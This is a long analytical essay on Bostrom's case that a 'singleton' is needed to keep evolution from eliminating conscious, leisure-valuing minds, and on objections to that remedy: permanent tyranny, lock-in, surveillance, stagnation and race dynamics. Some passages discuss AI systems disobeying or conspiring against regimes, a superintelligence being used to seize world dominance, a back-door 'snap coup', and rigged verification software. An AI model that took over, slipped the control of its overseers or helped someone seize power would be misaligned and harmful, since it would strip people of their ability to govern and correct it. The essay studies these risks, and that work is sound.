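So far none of this requires a singleton, since any country could collect such a tax. But Bostrom then argues that no country could keep collecting it while it had rivals that didn't.

In the illustration, the taxed country's economy grows 5 percent more slowly than that of a rival whose inhabitants are all fitness-maximizers. By the time the rival's economy has doubled 100 times, the taxed country's has doubled 95 times, so it has shrunk 32-fold relative to the rival's. The tax stops selection among the country's inhabitants, but selection now occurs among countries.

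The taxed country grows slowly because half its wealth belongs to eudaemonic agents, who spend some of it on living. The tax doesn't slow growth, because it only moves wealth from one group to another. An untaxed country that began with the same half-and-half population would grow just as slowly at first, then speed up as its eudaemonic share shrank. After its fitness-maximizers had doubled 100 times, it would be about 16 times as rich as the taxed country, but its eudaemonic agents would have only a thirty-second as much wealth as the taxed country's. The tax would have greatly benefited the people it protected, as long as the richer country left them alone.

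A less ambitious country could almost keep up with its rival. To hold a eudaemonic minority at 1 percent of its wealth, it would need a tax of only 0.1 percent, and after the rival's 100 doublings its size relative to the rival would have fallen by only about 7 percent. Bostrom's claim that eudaemonic powers would become marginal, die out or abandon their policies is therefore too strong for a power that only wants to keep a few musicians. The claim is much more plausible for a power that devotes a large part of its wealth to eudaemonic life. Bostrom would also regard a world with only a few musicians as a terrible waste.

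A government might also repeal its tax now if it expected a rival to outgrow and conquer it within fifty years. Bostrom points out that such anticipation could immediately produce what selection would otherwise take a long time to bring about. But if two governments both foresee where the race leads and neither wants that outcome, each has a reason to seek an agreement, provided it can trust the other to keep it.

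### The idea of a singleton

Bostrom had been thinking about a world order without such rivals for years. In a mailing-list message of 8 September 1998, he defined a singleton as a power that "does not face any external competition" and is constrained only by physics and its own standards. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom was correcting Yudkowsky, who had credited him with the idea of a "noncompetitive ecology", by pointing out that a singleton could allow ferocious competition inside itself.

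In November, Yudkowsky (1998) suggested in *SI: Singleton and programming* that ideal efficiency would require a single entity in all the universes. He asked whether humanity really needed five billion copies of the algorithm for walking. Anders Sandberg had objected that a mind with only one copy of each skill might find that it had left one of them in the outer solar system.

Two days later Bostrom wrote that he was still looking for "a really good definition", but that a singleton need not have one mind and could contain many independent ones. He associated singletons with global efficiency. Hanson's race to colonize space, for example, could not happen in one, because the race would waste resources that everyone could have used. Bostrom left open what the efficiency would be for, but one possibility was to let humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion.

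Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, thought "noncoercive world government" would be a good name for this, and that the oddness of the phrase showed how hard it would be to satisfy all of Bostrom's wishes. Bostrom replied with the example of a population of uploads. A singleton could arrange their world so that they physically could not injure one another, steal, or forcibly stop others from forming their own communities. For example, there might be no command that would let an upload take a neighbour's property.

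This would answer the worry that fitness-maximizers would rob eudaemonic agents, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for distrusting markets. But fitness-maximizers could still outgrow eudaemonic agents without stealing from them, so the singleton in the 2004 paper has to change who multiplies fastest as well as keep the peace.

The definition in *What is a Singleton?* fits the larger task of steering evolution. Bostrom says the agency at the top of the world order can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. The 1998 definition was mainly about the absence of rivals. A single isolated tribe might have no rivals and still be unable to collect taxes, so it could not steer evolution.

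A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, an alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or an upload that had enhanced itself enough to dominate the world. Some of these would be dreadful to live under, but a machine might enforce only a few background rules and go almost unnoticed in daily life. If every advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count them together as a singleton. He adds in the 2004 paper that a singleton could permit new ways of living because it could intervene later if one turned out badly, whereas trying to prevent dangerous minds from ever arising would result in a "fossilized world."

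The most abstract form of singleton is a moral code that enforces itself by telling its followers to favour one another. Suppose followers trade only with uploads who keep some time for play. If nine-tenths of the world follows the code, an upload who never stops working loses nine-tenths of her possible customers, and few gains in productivity would make up for that. The code would have changed the fitness function without any government. But if only a tenth of the world followed it, the followers would be short of customers, so someone would have to help the code spread beyond that minority.

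A singleton can be a code or a machine, so the idea is broader than world government. It is also more demanding in one respect, because a government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and the race for distant stars.

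### Would one form?

In 1998, Bostrom stated the "singleton thesis" that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". In *What is a Singleton?* he removed the deadline, and he thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one.

One reason Bostrom thought a singleton might form is that people have organized themselves into ever larger groups, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and regional alliances, and this trend points towards a single order. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence could also make a global order easier to enforce, although he admits that cryptography could make centralized control harder. Support might grow if global problems became more obvious. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and another catastrophe might lead to something stronger.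 Finally, one agency might get so far ahead in AI or molecular nanotechnology, the precise construction of things from molecules, that it could stop everyone else from catching up.

The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Assadi also describes it, but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world and that there have been competing entities throughout history. Groups have often united against other groups, and a world order would have no outsiders to unite against, so uniting the whole world might be harder than the earlier steps. The League of Nations and the United Nations left their members' armies under national control, so both fall far short of a singleton.

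The possibility of a decisive lead is a better argument, because it does not require everybody's consent. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. This overstates the effect, because a country with 15 percent that outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 76 percent.

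Even a country much richer than its rivals might not be able to rule the world. Assadi observes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. Economic growth might also accelerate in several countries at about the same time. But a country that alone learned to block nuclear missiles might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

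To steer evolution, a singleton would also have to last. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time life on Earth has left. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be permanently stable if surveillance and control over minds let it prevent every internal challenge.

### Is a singleton necessary?

Whether eudaemonic life needs a singleton is a separate question from whether one will form. Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an "evolutionary future", one that competition brings about and almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

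If an evolutionary future is inevitable when world government, coordination and a defensive advantage are all missing, it is at least as likely as that combination. For example, someone might think there is a 60 percent chance of no world government, a 50 percent chance that coordination would then fail, and, if it did, a 50 percent chance that defenders would lack the advantage they need. They should then give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 15 percent. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers. The 15 percent is also not the probability of the outcome Bostrom feared, because an evolutionary future could turn out well. But coordination and defence are possible exceptions to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could steer evolution.

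Bostrom considers one possible exception in a passage he calls a detour. It relies on permanent commitments, which mind scans might make possible. If a war broke out over resources, coalitions would bargain for uncommitted agents, including eudaemonic ones.

Eudaemonic agents could do well in such a bargain even if they were few. Suppose one coalition has 49 percent of the world's military strength, its enemy has 48 percent, and uncommitted eudaemonic agents have 3 percent. Either side would gain a majority by recruiting them, so they could demand much more than 3 percent of the spoils, perhaps including protection for their way of life. Their allies could not betray them after the victory.

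This would save only those who joined the winning side, and only if they made their deals while they were still worth recruiting. It also assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. Bostrom's main reply is that the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, so this route would also end in a singleton, but only after a war. The alliance would also have to control evolution among its own members, perhaps by taxing eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents differently and banning the most dangerous types, or its descendants might overturn the agreement. This is a good reply if one side wins, but if the war ended in a stalemate between two permanent coalitions, there would be no singleton, and each coalition would have to worry about the other's growth whenever it subsidized eudaemonic agents.

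### Treaties

If posthumans could make unbreakable commitments, they might not need the war, because separate powers could agree to collect the same tax and none would fall behind.

People sometimes solve such problems without a ruler. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, protected their fishing grounds in the 1970s by limiting licences and dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everybody took turns at the good ones, and they caught cheats themselves. States also cooperated to limit CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, although no world government could force them to.

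A treaty to protect eudaemonic life would be harder to keep, because cheating would make the cheat stronger. Suppose two powers agree to the 5 percent tax, but one secretly drops it and replaces its eudaemonic agents with fitness-maximizers. If the cheat doubled ten times before anyone noticed, it would be 41 percent larger than its partner. If inspectors caught it after one doubling, it would be only 3.5 percent larger. The treaty would therefore need frequent inspections and a reliable penalty.

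Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who explained why two rational states might fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both. One reason is that each has secrets. For example, the United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Another is that states can't guarantee their own future behaviour. Suppose two states agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources accordingly. The favoured state could then use its larger share to demand more.

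Technology could help with both problems. Each state could put a large sum in escrow and lose it if it broke the treaty. AI systems might show one another their code to prove they would keep their promises, or rivals might jointly build robots that enforced the agreement automatically. But each side would then have to trust the machine. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that would seem to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. AI systems built like today's might also find one another's code as hard to interpret as a brain.

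If technology did make treaties reliable, Bostrom could answer that such a treaty would be a singleton, since he counts stable alliances of leading powers as singletons. Assadi admits that the line between a world government and strong coordination is blurred, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or several under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But a broader definition makes Bostrom's conclusion less informative. "Only a singleton can steer evolution" may mean little more than that all the strongest powers would have to cooperate, though it sounds like a case for something close to world government.

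Some treaties would still fall outside his definition of a singleton. The states that limited CFCs, for example, did not create an agency that could allocate territory or defeat every threat to its own supremacy. If one narrow rule, such as a minimum tax on outsourcing, were enough to protect eudaemonic life, separate powers might need only a treaty limited to that rule. The CFC precedent is not very encouraging, though, because industry could replace those gases at modest expense, while this treaty would require every power to give up some growth for as long as the competition lasted.

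### Strong defences

A country that could defend itself easily would not need a treaty. In the illustration, the taxed country's wealth relative to its rival eventually falls to 1/32 of its starting level. If defence were so much easier than attack that a country could hold out against an enemy 32 times as rich, it could keep funding eudaemonic activities. A world of many such countries could protect eudaemonic life without a singleton.

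Strong defences are the clearest exception to Bostrom's claim that falling behind economically leads to marginalization, extinction or surrender. They would rule out extinction and remove the need to surrender, but they would not prevent marginalization. A taxed country's rival would still reach unclaimed stars first, so the country would keep what it had but miss most of what it could have gained. Defence would help more if it became strong only after eudaemonic agents had secured a large share.

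Nobody knows whether future weapons will favour attack or defence. Borders protect a country only from outsiders, so each country would also need policies to keep its own fitness-maximizers from taking over.

### Rivals from other civilizations

A singleton on Earth would have rivals if another civilization could reach it. Bostrom allows for many singletons in the universe, so long as they are too far apart to affect one another. If two of them met, the one that had spent its wealth on pursuits such as music might be at a disadvantage.

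In remarks from the 2004 SL4 discussion that Wilson quotes, Sebastian Hagen argued that two civilizations would hardly ever reach superintelligence at about the same time, given how long the universe has existed. One of them would probably have much longer to build and do research before they met, and this head start could matter far more than any inefficiency caused by preferring eudaemonic agents. A civilization that began spreading at nearly the speed of light a million years before its neighbour could fill a galaxy the size of ours before the neighbour launched its first probe.

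Hagen's argument is convincing for a single meeting with a younger civilization, but it does not apply to an older one. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that competition would become a problem again whenever civilizations from different planets met. In a later paper, *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom argues that humanity is most likely not alone. He uses "cosmic host" for the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale, which might include galactic civilizations, superintelligences or the makers of a simulation we live in. If he is right, a world order on Earth might be only a local power. Its eudaemonic policies could still survive, because older civilizations that had reached lasting agreements among themselves might have no reason to compete with it.

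Wilson replied to Hagen that the problem was competition between agents within one civilization, not between alien powers. He thought that even if a ruling machine stopped minds from doing nasty things to one another, meaningful competition would continue unless the machine separated minds with subjectivity from those without it. This supports Bostrom's view that a singleton must do more than enforce property rights. It also means that Hagen's argument, even if correct, answers only one objection to Bostrom's remedy and does not reduce the original danger.

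A singleton could also create its own rivals by colonizing space, since it could not quickly discipline a colony a thousand light years away. Bostrom suggests sending only colonists who fundamentally want to obey its basic laws. These laws would require them to pass this desire on to their descendants and to check each new generation more strictly as technology improved. He expects the probability of defection to approach zero.

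Whether that would be enough depends on how fast the chance approached zero, because the number of colonies would be growing. Suppose every colony founds two more, and the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting. If the chance halved with each generation, the doubling of colonies would cancel the improvement, and after 1,000 generations about one colony would have defected on average. If the chance fell by three-quarters each time, the risk of any defection would stay below about 1 in 500 forever. Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone large-scale colonization until it had the technology to guarantee its own stability, though waiting would be risky if another civilization was already on its way.

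## Objections to a singleton as the cure

If a singleton could keep distant colonies loyal for millions of years, it could also keep itself in power for that long, however badly it ruled. Someone might therefore accept that only a singleton could steer evolution and still prefer the risks of competition.

### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom himself raised the basic objection in 2005. If a singleton goes wrong, there are no other states to limit the damage. In a world of many states, others may overtake a state that ruins its economy, or invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach those who stay, and the example of happier countries may inspire a revolution.

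Replacing many societies with a singleton does not by itself make the average outcome worse. Suppose each of a hundred independent societies of equal size has a one in ten chance of falling under terrible rulers. On average, ten societies and a tenth of all people will end up under such rulers. A singleton with the same one in ten chance would put either everybody or nobody under them, which gives the same average. But if neighbours rescue half of the ten bad societies, only five stay bad, whereas nobody can rescue a bad singleton.

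Competition from neighbouring countries would help much less against the danger that worried Bostrom in 2004, that evolution could select away consciousness and leisure. Such competition corrects mistakes that weaken a society, but on his assumptions a country would become stronger by replacing its musicians with unconscious modules.

He suggested that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within its borders. People could compare them and move between them, which would restore some of the protection that independent states give one another. But a singleton would do this only if it was already fairly good, and none of the societies inside it could overrule it.

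### Stagnation

Sandberg raised an early version of another objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in November 1998, six years before Bostrom finished his paper. He argued that Yudkowsky's ideally efficient single entity, without separate parts, would be very hard to change. He added that when a goal is unclear or requires complex information, top-down planning tends to work worse than bottom-up solutions, even if those duplicate a lot of work.

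Yudkowsky answered that billions of copies of one skill could all fail in the same way, so a few different methods might be safer. He also thought that top-down and bottom-up design reflected the limits of human engineers and of evolution, and that a much better mind would need neither. He wrote "Ya got me" when Sandberg asked what the efficiency was for.

That admission matters more to Bostrom's remedy than the rest of the exchange. A much better mind might find the best way to reach a known goal, but "protect lives worth living" is the kind of unclear goal Sandberg meant. People have learned a lot about which lives are worth living by watching others try them.

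Ten years later the legal scholar Ilya Somin made a political version of the objection. In *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he listed three dangers of world government, from the most likely to the most serious. It would stifle diversity and competition, it would leave dissatisfied people with nowhere to emigrate, and it might become totalitarian. A later essay for the Cato Institute adds that voter ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, would be worse under a world government.

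The philosopher William MacAskill uses ancient China as an example in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). While China was divided, philosophers of many schools competed for the patronage of rival states. The Qin dynasty united the country in 221 BC, favoured one school and suppressed the others. It collapsed within fifteen years, but emperors of the next dynasty promoted Confucianism, which remained the official philosophy for most of the following two thousand years. The example shows that unification can end a contest of ideas, though the first doctrine an empire imposes may not last.

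Bostrom replies that people wrongly expect every singleton to be rigid, unimaginative and keen to expand its own powers, like a large human bureaucracy. He suggests that a superintelligent machine might even use artificial evolution to increase the diversity of its society, if diversity served its goals. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't tell us which kind of singleton to expect.

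Bostrom argues against preventing dangerous minds from ever arising by comparing the resulting "fossilized world," where experiments are banned, to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The rulers in the novel breed and condition people to be content, and they suppress science and art that might unsettle them. But the novel's society is also a world state without rivals, so a critic could use the comparison against Bostrom's own remedy, a singleton.

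### Permanent tyranny

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gave the best-known argument that a world government might become a lasting tyranny. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which tried to control nearly every part of life, did not last long at full strength. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because the next leaders did not want to rule the same way. Caplan argued that technology might solve this problem of succession. Medicine could keep a dictator alive much longer, and personality tests could help him choose loyal officials. A world government would also have no free neighbours for its subjects to envy.

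In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. In the chapter, he raised this to 25 percent if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number did not fall. He also warned that people who wanted a world government to prevent catastrophes might be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe.

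Caplan admitted that his numbers involved guesswork, and they are useful mainly for showing how much he thought depended on having more than one country. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin recommended the chapter and agreed that a world regime would have no rival to overthrow it or set a better example. But he put the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far below 50 percent, even if a world government formed.

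Ancient Egypt offers some evidence that isolation helps a regime last. Tim Worstall, a reader commenting on an earlier Econlib post about the subject (2005), wrote that it had few outside influences and kept a similar system for thousands of years. But Egypt broke apart several times and foreign kings conquered it more than once, which weakens the example. However, the pharaohs lacked modern surveillance, which might help a regime last longer.

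### Watching everyone

Bostrom reached a similar remedy by a different argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one so far. As an example, he asked what would have happened if people had found an easy way to make nuclear bombs at home. Even if only one person in a million had wanted to destroy a city, no city would have been safe.

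He thought a civilization that drew such a ball would need policing good enough to stop nearly every individual who tried to use the technology, and global governance strong enough to stop states. As an example of such policing, he imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wore a device that continuously recorded sound and video for software to check. He acknowledged that such a system could help a despotic government stay in power, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. He offered the scheme for consideration and did not recommend building it immediately.

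A singleton that steered evolution might need to watch its inhabitants even more closely. Uploads could multiply so quickly that if inspectors missed one hidden data centre, its occupants might soon outnumber everyone else. Inspectors would also have to determine which minds qualified for the subsidy, which they could not do with cameras worn around people's necks.

The best reply is that inspection need not reveal much, because software could examine a mind, report only whether it qualified for a subsidy, and then erase the data. This might protect people from nosy officials, but it would not protect them from rulers, who could change the software to check whether a mind plans to vote against the government as well as whether it plays.

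### Lock-in

In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" that machines as capable as people would make lock-in feasible, meaning that some set of values or institutions could become fixed for an extremely long time. A written constitution lasts only as long as people interpret it in the old way, and each generation interprets it a little differently. Software can keep exact copies of a set of values, along with saved versions of the minds that first applied them. If later officials began to drift, the institution could compare them with the saved versions and restore those. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

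MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) how the same machines could help a small group take power and keep it. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. With loyal automated armies and offices, he could rely on far fewer people. He might also be able to make the loyalty of his AI systems permanent, whereas he can never be certain of his human supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that without competition from other states, a global government's constitution could last an extremely long time.

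Bostrom hoped these technologies would let a singleton that protected eudaemonic life resist subversion, but they would work equally well for one that tortured dissidents.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) presents the contrary view that AI makes authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous systems might disobey, break the law or conspire against the regime, and threats of punishment would not deter them. They would also put millions of citizens out of work, leaving them idle and angry.

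A bad singleton might not last, but only if its rulers failed to control their machines, which might then replace the regime with something no better. If the rulers kept control, angry citizens would face machine police that could not change sides. A good singleton would also risk losing control, since it would rely on the same kind of machine to enforce its tax.

### Who decides which lives count?

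A singleton that favoured eudaemonic agents would have to decide who they were. Bostrom suggests it might restrict what non-eudaemonic agents can own, and prohibit the creation of agents with psychopathic tendencies. Wrongly excluding a conscious mind would do it serious harm. Suppose a singleton contained a trillion minds, half of them conscious, and its test for consciousness classified 95 percent of each group correctly. It would deny 25 billion conscious minds their rights and pay subsidies to 25 billion that felt nothing.

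In 2004, Hagen asked on SL4 by what right people judge a society they don't understand. The question was mostly theoretical then, but it becomes urgent if the judge controls the whole world. A mind that one country wrongly classed as unconscious might escape to another, but it could not escape a singleton that made the same mistake.

The most ambitious answer at the time was Yudkowsky's "collective volition", a proposal to build a very intelligent machine that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on the result. Nobody would have to list worthwhile activities, because the machine would discover, for example, whether people who understood music and mathematics perfectly would still want both.

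Wilson took the proposal seriously but saw a problem. The process would replace each person with a series of wiser imagined versions. One of these might lose something the original would have treasured, in a way that the original couldn't recognize and the wiser version wouldn't report. An imagined self who had outgrown jokes might never mention that they were gone. Wilson thought the machine would have to act as a neutral party and look for such losses, though he noted that this created further difficulties. The problem resembles the drift of values under competition, except that a singleton could impose one mistaken result on everybody at once.

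Instead of choosing a single list, a more modest singleton could protect any conscious mind that wanted protection and let each decide how to live. That would reduce the harm from narrow-minded officials, but they would still have to decide which minds were conscious. If they also had to prevent an all-work world, they could not treat every choice alike, because some minds would choose to do nothing but work.

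Milan Ćirković objects on principle to making the future less diverse. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he argues that the worst evils in history, including the Holocaust and the purges of Stalin and Mao, came from attempts to impose uniformity, not from diversity. He regards the freedom to become different as a right, so suppressing it would be wrong even if it prevented some wars. He was criticizing another philosopher's paper, but he adds in a note that much of the argument might apply to Bostrom's singleton, and that all realistic singletons might be repugnant.

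The objection that a singleton would destroy diversity is strong against one that bans ways of life, but much weaker against one that only taxes those who copy themselves fastest. Uncontrolled competition can also destroy diversity, when beings that work crowd out beings that play. A limit on copying still takes away a freedom, but it may preserve others.

### Selection among the rulers

Bostrom claimed that a singleton would have no rivals to bring selection back. But it would still contain officials, factions and ideas, some of which would spread at the expense of others.

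Suppose that 1 percent of a singleton's officials care more about their faction than about eudaemonic life. They work harder to get their friends appointed, so their number grows by 20 percent relative to the other officials in each round of appointments. After about 25 rounds, they hold half the posts. This requires no coup, and the constitution might not change at all while officials gradually find reasons to collect less tax from their friends.

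Elections would be hard to make fair if voters could copy themselves. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that uploads might run their world through a shared operating system, with a majority of perhaps 80 percent controlling its most basic rules. If every copy had a vote, and 1 percent of the uploads doubled their numbers each month while nobody else made copies, that 1 percent would become an 80 percent majority in less than nine months. The rules could instead give each family of copies one vote, but then a lineage of a billion distinct people would have no more say than one person who had never made a copy.

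Ideas also compete. Everyone who paid the tax on outsourcing would have a reason to welcome the theory that modules thought to be unconscious are in fact conscious, so the theory might spread even if it were false.

Bostrom wrote that a stable singleton would have to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution from arising. This might work, particularly if the singleton kept its officials' minds from changing in the way that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. But if no faction could subvert the constitution, probably nobody could correct it either. If the first officials had the wrong theory of consciousness, their successors, with minds fixed in the same way, would still be applying it a million years later.

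### Could it govern the stars?

Even a well-run singleton might lose control of its colonies. Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that nobody could build a government for interstellar space. The argument starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler would fight out of competition, fear and the desire for a fearsome reputation. Hobbes called the ruler who could keep the peace Leviathan. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher sets out Torres's three reasons for thinking that an interstellar Leviathan is impossible:

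- Colonists would adapt to different worlds and redesign themselves, until they became separate species with different emotions and little mutual understanding.
- Vast distances would make it hard to agree on common institutions or even to communicate.
- Future weapons might be so destructive, and so hard to trace or deter, that the threat of retaliation would not keep the peace.

Torres considered whether space colonies might stay at peace without a ruler, as democracies and trading partners often do on Earth. But colonies might not be democracies or trade with one another. Torres concluded that people should put off colonizing space, and that "the longer the delay, the better".

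Danaher doubts that isolation would lead to war, because people fight when they want the same scarce things and see one another as a threat. He asks why anyone should care what neighbours are doing 200 light years away. He also thinks Torres's argument, like some of Bostrom's, gives too much weight to outcomes that are barely plausible.

Ćirković replies that messages take only minutes or hours to cross the solar system, and a few years or decades to reach nearby stars. With longer lives, those delays would be no worse than the ones some ancient empires dealt with. Only much larger civilizations would face delays of thousands of years. He also thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage, because they would be at home and could destroy whatever the attackers came for. As for weapons that could destroy a galaxy, he calculates that tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take at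 least the energy released by converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. It would also take ten million years or more, which would give the victims time to prepare.

His claim that posthumans would have outgrown aggression is less convincing. He says that uploads would not inherit the biological drives behind human wars, and that they could copy themselves easily and spread without pressure from their surroundings. But easy copying could make matter and energy scarce, and two minds that felt no anger could still fight over a star they both needed.

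These replies weaken Torres's prediction of war, but they don't show that Bostrom's remedy would work. If colonies are too far apart to fight each other, a singleton couldn't tax them either, which is why Bostrom wanted to build the desire to obey into the colonists before they left.

All three of Torres's reasons count against that proposal. Colonists would have to keep the desire when they redesigned themselves, and nobody on Earth could quickly check whether they had. Even one colony that lost it and had very powerful weapons might do great harm before the others knew. Bostrom suggests that the singleton postpone colonization until it could prevent this. Torres also wanted a delay, but Bostrom's would be temporary. Ćirković objects to delay because other civilizations could take the resources meanwhile, and because natural disasters always endanger a species confined to one planet.

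Bostrom's proposal also faces a moral objection. Colonists who could not want to disobey would be useful to any singleton, whatever its laws. If the laws were unjust, the colonists would carry the injustice to every star they reached and never object, so critics who fear a permanent tyranny would see the proposal as a way to spread one.

### Getting there by race or conquest

Some of the worst harm might come before a singleton existed. Bostrom warned in 2005 that trying to create one by force would be costly and risky if its opponents were powerful. He added that trying to prevent one could sometimes be just as risky.

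Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late November 2008. Yudkowsky expected that an artificial intelligence might improve itself so quickly that it or its builders could take over the world before anybody could react. Hanson warned against talking about technology in this way in his 29 November post "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that people who believe they are in a total war refuse to share or trade, tolerate no dissent or luxury at home, and put everything into growing and fighting. He called such a war "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because it exists as soon as a substantial group believes it does. Most rivals in modern societies compete within a system of peace and property, and he hoped that firms selling uploads would do the same.

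Hanson's description of total war closely resembles Bostrom's second scenario, a life of all work and no fun. A country that gave up luxuries to win the race for a singleton would be living the life that the singleton was supposed to prevent.

Yudkowsky answered the next day in "Singletons Rule OK". He defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to give whoever is ahead the option of forming a singleton. He argued that whether a technology is winner-take-all depends on how it works, not on how people talk about it, and that having the option doesn't oblige anyone to shoot or starve their rivals.

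He found the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". Independent powers would waste huge resources on guarding against one another, and most of their descendants would be racing to seize the next star. Nobody could abolish slavery either, because a sadist who owned a well-defended star could run enormous numbers of captive minds on computers around it, and no one could rescue them. Preventing this would require a lasting rule that applied everywhere. If no machine could take over quickly, he wanted uploads to agree on a central constitution.

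In the comments, Hanson conceded that people might well want a singleton if they could choose its kind, but he was wary of the total war that creating it might require. Everyone else would take an AI project's announced plan to take over the world as a declaration of war. If its builders were wrong about how easy this was, they would provoke a serious conflict and gain nothing. Yudkowsky protested that he had not stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket.

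Much of the dispute was about how steeply a lead would grow. Yudkowsky distinguished three cases. If a lead brings little advantage, nobody can take over. If a lead grows only because rivals keep secrets from one another, sharing would keep them roughly level, and he accepted that in this case fear of a race could cause one. But if one discovery can suddenly put its owner far ahead, sharing everything up to that point will not help. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged to the last case, but Hanson was still waiting for him to explain why.

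Shulman had pointed out another difficulty in the same exchange. If ordinary people are to keep their wealth in a world full of uploads, the uploads must be obedient and easy to control. But whoever controls obedient uploads could also use them to create a singleton by conquest.

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the first actor to develop a superintelligence could use it to stop every other AI programme, by threats or military action, and so make its own dominance permanent. Whoever controlled the system might then overthrow the winning country's political and military authorities in a "snap coup", perhaps through a back door that an engineer had hidden in the software. Even a democracy that won the race might therefore produce a singleton ruled by a dictator.

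Bostrom's best argument for starting early is that a singleton created by agreement, before anyone had a decisive lead, could share its benefits more fairly than one imposed by a winner. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that the political scientist Alexander Wendt has suggested that a world state is "inevitable". If so, people could influence only what kind of world state emerged and how. But Wendt's prediction is far from certain, and a premature attempt to create a singleton could start the war that the agreement was meant to avoid.

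### Which mistakes could people undo?

Competition and a singleton make different mistakes hard to correct.

| Mistake | With several independent powers | Under a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| A ruinous economic plan | Rivals overtake the country, or its people leave | It lasts until the rulers give it up |
| Treating conscious minds as unconscious | Some may escape to a better country | They have nowhere to go |
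| Letting all-work minds displace the rest | A power that resists alone may fall behind | The rulers can raise the tax |
| Wasting nearby stars in a race | Nobody can get them back | The rulers can prevent the race |
| Obeying a dictator who never dies | Rivals may defeat him, or he may defeat them | Nobody outside can remove him |

The table assumes that a singleton's rulers want to correct the mistake. If they don't, a singleton can be worse than competition in every row. Independent powers don't need good intentions to correct a ruinous plan, because they gain by overtaking the country that adopts it. But if consciousness and play are competitive disadvantages, those powers have no such incentive to prevent their loss.

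Caplan estimates that lasting tyranny is about 25 percentage points more likely if one country rules the world than if the number of countries doesn't fall. By that estimate, if a thousand-year tyranny and the disappearance of eudaemonic life were equally bad, creating a world government would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of the disappearance by more than 25 points. Bostrom never claimed a reduction that large, and he saw no strong reason to believe that competition would lead to disaster. But Caplan's figure is one person's guess about ordinary world governments, so it is weak evidence about a singleton that is only a narrow moral code or a machine designed to resist tyranny.

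A tyrannical singleton and the extinction of eudaemonic agents are not equally bad either. People under a tyranny could still love one another and hope for its end, and any who survived it could rebuild. If eudaemonic agents died out, nobody would be left who wanted to bring them back. But a world of unconscious modules would contain no suffering, while a tyrant could create enormous numbers of minds in order to torment them. Someone who thinks preventing agony matters most might prefer the world without consciousness.

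According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), neither concentrating power nor spreading it is automatically safe, and anyone who predicts a permanent disaster should explain why the available corrections would fail. For concentrated power, Caplan's explanation is that a world tyranny would have no neighbours and might have no problem of succession. For dispersed power, Bostrom's is that a power which protected eudaemonic life would fall behind one that didn't. Both explanations depend on technology that does not exist yet, and each has a plausible exception, since rebellious machines might bring down the tyranny and strong defences might protect the power that fell behind.

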